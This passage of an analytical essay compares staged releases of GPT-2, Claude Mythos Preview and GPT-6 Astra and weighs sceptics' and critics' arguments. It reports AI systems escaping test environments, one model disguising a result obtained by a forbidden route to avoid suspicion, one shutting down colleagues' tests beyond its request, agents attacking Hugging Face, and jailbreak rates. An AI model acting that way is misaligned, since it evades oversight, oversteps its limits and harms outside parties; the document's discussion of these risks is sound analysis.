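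OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. The announcement's signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic.

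In May, OpenAI published a version with about 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners who worked on AI and security. The 774-million version followed in August and the full model in November. Before the May release, the company considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might replicate it, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* left open the possibility that misuse or a partner's findings would stop the release of the full model.

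The partners found some cause for concern. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, some of them selected by a person. In one group, 72 per cent judged the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy.

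OpenAI published the full model anyway. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and said the last increase in size seemed to add little danger. People gave the 355-million-parameter version's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. The final gain was small, but a developer who compares each model only with the one before it could justify almost any release by keeping each step small enough.

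### Ridicule, and what the delay achieved

Many researchers thought the February announcement was absurd. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* suggested that the headlines should have read "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused the company of using the danger as clickbait. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* reports another complaint, that OpenAI had broken a norm among laboratories of sharing their code, data and trained models.

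The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton made the most serious objection on his blog that February. He accepted that software for fabricating realistic text carried risks, but considered GPT-2 "science-as-usual", an advance that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might produce within a month or two. He therefore thought OpenAI achieved nothing by withholding it. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had expected others to copy the model and only wanted to buy time, Lipton replied that trying to answer an objection isn't the same as answering it convincingly. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, however, defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

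Lipton was right about replication. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, but none of them had published a full-size model. Teams at Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted a similar staged approach. The delay was therefore still effective after six months, partly because other people chose to cooperate with it.

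It is much harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. Little misuse came to light, but that could also be because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that the staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which quotes Huyen, argues that the precedent went unused for years because companies turned to testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 report, found in 2023 that large companies had become more closed since GPT-2, especially with their most powerful models. OpenAI had eventually made GPT-2's weights public, but large companies often restricted access to later models without going on to release the weights.

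Solaiman also describes how a staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. Serious research on a model's effects on society takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its chosen partners

Anthropic had far more concrete evidence for its warning in April 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described some of these flaws in detail and said the model had found nearly all of those without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine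 just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Mythos Preview had improved most at turning flaws into working attacks, which is more dangerous than finding them. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder. The three flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had already been fixed, so outsiders could examine them. For many of the rest, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of a flaw, so that it can later prove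 it knew about the flaw without revealing it now.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model only for defensive security. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

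Anthropic chose organisations whose software very many people depend on, so fixing a flaw in it also protects their customers. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) describes the roughly 50 organisations as vendors of critical infrastructure. But the partners also gained access that their competitors couldn't buy. CrowdStrike used the best tool in its field with free credits, while a small security company competing with it had to do without. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects to ever-tighter limits on access as a general answer to the danger, because such limits consolidate power over AI.

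Anthropic responded by widening the group. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. The company also launched a security product based on its public models and offered its partners' flaw-finding tools to trusted security teams on request. It accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools eventually. The expanded group still had only a few hundred members, and Anthropic continued to choose them.

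### Best aligned and most dangerous

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but also wrote that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released (quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*).

Anthropic compares a more capable model to a seasoned mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire them for harder climbs and may end up in more danger. Similarly, people trust a more capable model with longer and more important tasks, and supervise it less. If the model does try something harmful, it is also better at getting around restrictions and can do more damage.

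A calculation with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose an older model handles a million tasks and attempts something harmful in 10 of them. Safeguards stop all but 1 per cent of those attempts, and each success does one unit of damage. The expected damage is 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1. A newer model attempts something harmful only twice per million tasks, but people give it three million tasks, 5 per cent of its attempts succeed, and each success does five units of damage. The expected damage is then 6 × 0.05 × 5 = 1.5. The newer model attempts harm a fifth as often per task, but its expected damage is 15 times as high. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) similarly makes separate estimates of how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The company still put the overall risk at "very low".

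On rare occasions, earlier versions of the model seriously misbehaved. One version escaped a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. Another obtained an answer by a forbidden route and then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a researcher asking the model to stop one test running on a server. The model shut down every similar test that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

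Anthropic's two claims don't contradict each other, but its claim about alignment is less certain than it sounds. Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Late in its evaluation, it found that it had been at risk of overestimating how reliably it could monitor models' written reasoning. It also relied less than before on the good record of its earlier models, because the jump in capability was larger. It judged that the same methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

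### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic never expected to keep the lead for long. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Less than five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

A head start of a few months could still be useful, because attackers who get a powerful model later can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the benefit depends on how many are fixed and how many users install the fixes, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. Giving the model to more organisations would not necessarily speed up that work, and might add to the backlog for the volunteers who maintain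 much open-source software. Anthropic's case therefore depends more on its plan to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them than on the number found so far.

Anthropic also used the time to develop safeguards. In April it planned to try new ones on a less dangerous model before offering anything like Mythos to everyone. On 2 June it wrote that it didn't have safeguards strong enough for general access and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Later that month it released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of the model's powerful capabilities. A US government directive then suspended access to both.

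Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, objected that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and rushed the model out, and compared the episode with GPT-2. The release followed the plan Anthropic had announced in April, when it said its goal was to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale" once it had better safeguards. The timing is harder to defend, because outsiders had no good way to tell whether Anthropic had solved a difficult technical problem within weeks or lowered its standard. But Anthropic kept part of the restriction. In October it introduced three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities for security professionals, and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of them.

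### GPT-6 Astra's two levels of access

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement through its own safety framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, it confirmed them in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Astra became the first model it had placed at the Critical level.

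A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary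 account to full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI planned to offer Astra to the public soon. Ordinary users would get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers would get the fuller capabilities, followed later by approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would at first also interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

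This restriction works differently from the one on GPT-2. The small GPT-2 could not write as well as the large one, whatever anyone did to it. Astra already has the capabilities that its refusals and filters hold back, so an attacker who gets past them gains what OpenAI meant to withhold. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also uses automatic classifiers to look for misuse and treats accounts that seem risky more strictly. The refusal rate doesn't measure how much misuse would get past all these safeguards together.

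### The developer as judge

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer feared | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Attacks on software that everyone relies on | Attacks on well-protected systems, by users or by the model itself |
| What it withheld | The larger versions, the training data and the training code | The whole model, from everyone except partners | Advanced cyber capabilities |
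| For how long | Nine months for the full model | No general release planned; a successor with safeguards came out in June | Several weeks of delay for the public version; no end date for the restricted capabilities |
| Who judged | OpenAI, with research from four universities and institutes | Anthropic, with tests by outside groups, including government bodies | OpenAI, under its own safety framework |

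In all three cases, the company that built the model decided how dangerous it was and who could have it. In 2026 both companies judged their own models dangerous and lost some sales as a result, although sceptics suspected that the warnings were also good publicity. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted in The Decoder, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified.

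A company has more to gain from the later decision that its safeguards are good enough for a release. In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It left the details of its tests for a system card to be published at launch, so for two days readers had the verdict without most of the evidence. Anthropic had even more discretion over Mythos Preview. According to a footnote in its system card, the company's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. That counts in favour of Anthropic's sincerity, but it also means that the framework might have permitted a general release.

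The developers partly accept this objection. In 2019, OpenAI asked governments to monitor the capabilities and social effects of AI more systematically, to provide better evidence for decisions about publication. In April 2026, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, and it found it "alarming" that the industry was heading for superhuman systems without stronger ways to ensure safety. The developers also reply that somebody has to decide until such a body exists, and that the developer knows the model best.

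### Risk before release

Staged release does not prevent incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, research and training other models. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* left out harm from external use because so few outsiders had the model. The risk that Anthropic called higher than before came mainly from internal use, which continued while the model was withheld from the public.

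Based on tests it ran after the July attack, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the agents were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in a customer's hands. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company linked the incident and the early findings on Astra to the need for better monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

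Both companies reply that they now apply safeguards before release as well. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment, its first such review, before letting staff use the model widely. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the attack, tightened the isolation of its training systems, and held back its largest run until 28 August. It also gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra tried in none.

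That is a large improvement on a problem OpenAI already knew about, but a test modelled on one incident can't show how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation. In September, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had "increased uncertainty" about its own position after the recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

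## The case that the dangers are overstated

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models because of dangers they had mostly measured themselves, and many people doubted that the measurements supported what the companies implied in their announcements. The day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. LeCun dismissed the alarm a day later, and the security researcher Bruce Schneier called it mostly marketing.

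Sceptics said that Anthropic's test was easier than a real attack, that smaller models did nearly as well, that the advance was no faster than earlier ones, and that the company gained from the alarm. These objections have very different consequences. For example, showing that a danger will arrive in two years rather than today may not show that it will be any less severe.

### The Firefox test

Marcus's first reason was that Anthropic had turned off "sandboxing" in its test. A browser's sandbox stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would also have to get through it.

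*Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Mythos produced a full working attack on Firefox in 72 per cent of attempts, but nearly always by using the same two bugs, which have since been fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent. That is still higher than Opus 4.6's rate of about 1 per cent, but too low to have caused alarm in the press.

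Marcus was right about the test, and his conclusion was milder than his title. He called the demonstration a proof of concept, which showed that "we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order", but not an immediate threat. His claim was about when the threat would arrive, and it didn't hold for long, since by September OpenAI was reporting that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser.

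### Small models and the same bugs

AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding software flaws, gave some of Anthropic's published examples to smaller, cheaper models. Newport reported that all eight models in one experiment recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major find. LeCun replied to AISLE, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. Schneier went further in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, and said that many smaller models were just as capable.

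The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because AISLE handed each model the faulty function, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs. AISLE acknowledged that its results were an upper bound on what the models could do alone. If a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound functions will raise about 500 false alarms along with the real one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, liked another writer's comparison of Opus to a butter knife, which can cut a steak but isn't what you would use, and Mythos to a steak knife.

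AISLE's defenders reply that other software can do the searching and pass each function to a model, and that the company has found flaws in well-checked programs this way. Anthropic hadn't given a false-alarm rate either. Schneier (2026), writing with David Lie in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel". Anthropic's contractors mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings for the flaws it reported, but outsiders couldn't tell how much sound code it had wrongly flagged before that.

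If small models could do everything Mythos did, the danger would already be widespread and Anthropic's restrictions would achieve little, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The comparison is reassuring only if criminals have had good enough tools for some time and have done little damage with them. Newport comes close to this argument when he cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of the known flaws it was given. But AISLE's small models only recognised flaws, and turning a flaw into an attack is much harder. Schneier thinks this gap currently favours defenders and will shrink as stronger models become public.

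LeCun remains confident for a more general reason. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference that large language models were useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but that there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. If he is right, today's methods won't produce a system that can outwit humanity, which would greatly reduce the existential risk from them. It would reduce the risk of cyberattacks much less, because hackers can use a tool that is already superhuman at some coding even if it never reaches human-level intelligence.

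### An advance on schedule

Newport saw solid incremental progress in Mythos's score of 83.1 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. He also noted that Anthropic had credited the older model with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws, so the ability wasn't new. The improvement looks more impressive when measured by the failure rate, which fell by about half, from about 33 per cent to about 17 per cent.

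Marcus had also called the model only incrementally better, and he returned to the point in May. According to ClawdBytes' summary, *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), he argued that Mythos was on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He also objected to METR's widely quoted estimate that Mythos could complete software tasks that take a person 16 hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, which Marcus thinks is a low bar.

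Software that fails half the time is too unreliable for a hospital, but an attacker can still use it by trying repeatedly, as with jailbreaks. At a 50 per cent success rate, four independent attempts give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success, provided that the failures use few resources and don't alert anyone.

The security practitioner Daniel Miessler drew nearly the opposite lesson from the model's general improvement. In *We're Getting the Wrong Message from Mythos*, Miessler (2026) argued that the model hadn't been trained specifically for security and was good at it because it was better at every kind of work. This is compatible with Marcus's account of the trend. If capability has been rising steeply for years, another step of the usual size is no reason to expect danger either sooner or later than before. Marcus also claimed that exponential curves always flatten eventually.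 That could affect the size of the risk, but only if the curve flattened before models became dangerous, and he offers no way to tell when it will flatten.

### GPT-5 and the talk of a slowdown

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people had expected a great leap but found a modest improvement, and they thought AI progress was slowing. Marcus blamed a fundamental limitation of language models, which he argued don't generalise reliably beyond examples like those in their training data. Others began to say that human-level AI was further off than they had thought.

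Mowshowitz was among those who came to expect the danger later. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines*, a podcast episode from that period, notes that by then people generally understood GPT-5 to be right on trend. But he had also slightly raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, partly because the US government seemed increasingly captured by commercial interests and partly because reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, seemed to make them less aligned.

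The slowdown didn't happen. Mythos followed eight months after GPT-5, and within a year GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model in the GPT-5 series, had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. One disappointing product had been weak evidence about the pace of AI. Marcus's claim about generalisation could still be right, since a model can be unreliable on unfamiliar problems and still break into a company.

### What security officers worried about

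Cybersecurity professionals were split over Mythos, often for reasons that had little to do with the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, interviewed David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who has worked in the industry for 25 years. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities", he said, explaining that his profession already knew of many that nobody fixed. He added that Mythos did little about criminals who trick employees into letting them in, for instance by impersonating their boss.

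If attackers already have more open flaws than they can use, as Lindner argues, thousands of new ones add less danger than it would seem from their number. This argument is stronger for ordinary companies with old, unpatched software than for well-defended systems, where an unknown flaw may be the only way in. Lindner also expected China to have a similar model in five or six months, and an open-source version to follow within a year or two.

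Zach Lewis, who holds the same post at a university in St. Louis, was more worried, because people who barely know how to program could have an agent do the work. He still gave conventional advice, which was to fix known flaws and strictly limit what each employee's account can do. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, called the model "legitimately impressive" and said anyone who denied it was "coping", but complained that half the industry had forgotten how organisations actually get compromised.

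### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the fullest theory of why a new capability need not lead quickly to disaster. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

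"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes four stages in AI's spread from the laboratory to society. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Every stage takes time, and a better model does little to shorten the later ones. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

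In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society can worry less about the speed of development and focus on downstream defences, an approach they call resilience. They also think that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this doesn't "even seem particularly hard". Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers self-improving AI central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

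Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reader could believe their economic argument, that adoption will be slow, and reject their safety argument, that AI can be reliably controlled. Slow adoption would delay harm, while reliable control would reduce it whenever it occurred. The economic argument is strong for hospitals and banks, which have to test a product, train staff and satisfy regulators, but much weaker for criminals, who can skip those steps.

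Soon after GPT-5's release, and before the 2026 models existed, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. They found the surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 "strange", because their theory had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They saw GPT-5 as a sign that companies were turning from raw capability to usable products. By their reasoning, Mythos isn't evidence against their theory. That position is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test with any release. They do plan an early-warning system to show when AI agents can have transformative effects in particular fields, and they accept that their claims would be much harder to defend once agents reach that point.

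The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than any benchmark. They could answer that a company deploys a model whenever it gives the model tools and a possible route to the internet. But then deployment begins inside the laboratory, and the slow later stages would not protect the public from this early deployment.

### Who gains from the alarm

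Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (13 April 2026) that the announcement was "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked". The investor Marc Andreessen asked whether Anthropic was holding Mythos back only because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggested that the model might not be ready and that the company might want excitement before selling shares to the public. The newsletter Resilient Cyber noted that Mythos was credited with 271 Firefox fixes while Mozilla's security advisory for the same version had 41 entries, although one entry can cover several bugs.

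A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. If the company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 60 per cent of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a warning from a less trustworthy company would simply raise the estimate by less. It wouldn't push the estimate below 20 per cent unless the company was less likely to warn when the danger was real.

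Anthropic would also have taken a risk by inventing some of its claims. It had published hashes that committed it to particular flaws, and commenters on the forum essay observed that a bluff would soon have been exposed. They added that companies don't usually attract business customers by calling their product dangerous and listing their own mistakes.

In the same post that mentioned the PR play, Schneier wrote that the people who were panicking were correct about the problem and that only the timeline was uncertain. He later held to that view. In June the Guardian headlined a column of his with the claim that the Anthropic "Fable" saga proves "we have opened the AI Pandora's box". In a September essay for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, he and Barath Raghavan compared AI systems to the genies of old stories.

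After the July attack, the law professor Kate Klonick made the most careful version of the marketing argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She argues that OpenAI described its own containment failure as proof of how powerful its models were, shortly before an expected sale of shares, though she doesn't claim that it staged anything. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. She worries that lawmakers will respond with kill switches for unstoppable machines rather than the incident reports, independent audits of test environments, and liability for harm to outsiders that she thinks are needed.

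Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called the idea of a publicity stunt ridiculous in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He pointed out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and drawn in law enforcement. He took Klonick's kind of argument more seriously, but doubted that any publicity was worth the damage. Klonick's proposals don't depend on who is right, because a company that cuts corners with a powerful hacking system needs supervision whether or not it boasts about the system. A separate complaint is that such talk draws attention away from harm AI already does.

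### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to how people described the July attack. Common Dreams quotes her as saying that the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead to groupthink, because people can't tell autonomy from a faulty reward function, the rule that scores how well a system is doing. OpenAI had directed its agents to do a hacking task and given them the access they needed. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomy lets OpenAI escape blame and makes its products look unstoppable.

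Other specialists agreed with much of this. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, whom Klonick quotes, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, also complained that OpenAI had encouraged people to describe its agents in human terms.

Those who worry about loss of control reply that they never thought an AI system had to rebel to be dangerous. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, recalls the thought experiment of an AI system that is told to make paperclips and causes a catastrophe because it skillfully pursues that goal and no other. The agents in July were likewise trying to get a high score. The theory predicts a faulty objective as the cause, so pointing to one does not count against it. Researchers had made this prediction in advance, and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalled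 that others had often dismissed it as hypothetical or alarmist.

The word "rogue" partly fits the July attack. The agents did something nobody at OpenAI had approved, and the company didn't stop them in time to protect Hugging Face. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), which defends the word, notes that the agents never copied themselves to outside computers. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where the company could still switch them off.

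Khlaaf's point about engineering matters more than the vocabulary because, if ordinary containment is enough, a competent company can prevent such attacks however its models behave. She is probably right about July, since agents on machines with no path to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face. But these agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and each new model is better at finding such flaws. A laboratory could completely isolate its most dangerous tests, but most of the everyday work it wants agents to do requires some outside connection.

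## The case that talk of catastrophe serves companies and hides present harms

Khlaaf objected to the word "rogue" partly because it shifted blame from OpenAI to its software. Other researchers had made similar complaints for years. They argue that AI is already doing serious harm, that particular companies are responsible for it, and that talk of extinction draws attention, money and law away from that harm. Most of them also doubt that the models are as capable as companies claim, but their argument doesn't depend on that, because the maker of a very powerful model could still benefit from talking about the wrong danger.

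The best-known proponents of this view are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. With Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which describes language models as systems that string words together by probability without any grasp of meaning. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its 2023 letter calling for a pause, but all four rejected the letter.

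### The answer to the pause letter

DAIR (2023) published their reply three days after the letter. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, and they listed three kinds: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build their products, synthetic media was spreading oppression and polluting the supply of information, and a few people were gaining too much power.

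They also thought the letter's language did harm, because talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust a chatbot's answers too readily and to hold the software responsible for what its makers did. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", the four wrote. They argued that companies had chosen to race for profit and that governments could make them choose differently, so they rejected the idea that society can only choose how fast to run.

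They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and be legally accountable for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as artists whose work companies had used and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

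The reply criticizes the letter as a product of longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should count heavily in decisions today. The institute may hold that view, but it fits the signatories poorly, since Struckman and Kupiec found that relatively few of the early signatories they studied were mainly worried about extinction.

A larger gap in the reply is that the critics call the future risks imaginary without arguing the point at length. Attention to a danger is a distraction only if the danger deserves less. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent will think it deserves more attention than it gets, however bad the present harms are. To persuade that person, the critics would have to show that the risk is tiny, or that talking about it has bad effects even if it is real.

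### What the critics said in 2026

The new models didn't change these critics' minds. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, written for the media-watch group FAIR, treated Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview as a sales pitch, reasoning that a company that can destroy the world can presumably do a lot for a hedge fund. In May, Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, devoted an episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, to Senator Sanders, who had hosted a panel on AI's existential threat. They titled it *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. After the July attack on Hugging Face, they used the podcast to mock the news outlets that helped Altman spread his claim that the "singularity" had arrived.

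In September, Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) thought their sincerity hardly mattered, because talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid the harms people already knew about. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and New York had just banned AI from classrooms. But the timing has a simpler explanation. Investigators had published detailed findings on the July attack less than three weeks earlier, and Jacob Coxon, a junior Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Ghaffary in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

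In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf made the more specific charge that Anthropic's safety policy had always focused on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from existing products, such as a chatbot's everyday errors. Criminals had already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Anthropic has other policies on misuse, but Khlaaf is right that outsiders judge the company's safety largely by a document about the most extreme outcomes.

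### Whether one fear crowds out another

In its simplest form, the distraction argument is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

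Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be consistent across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

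| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Effect of the existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
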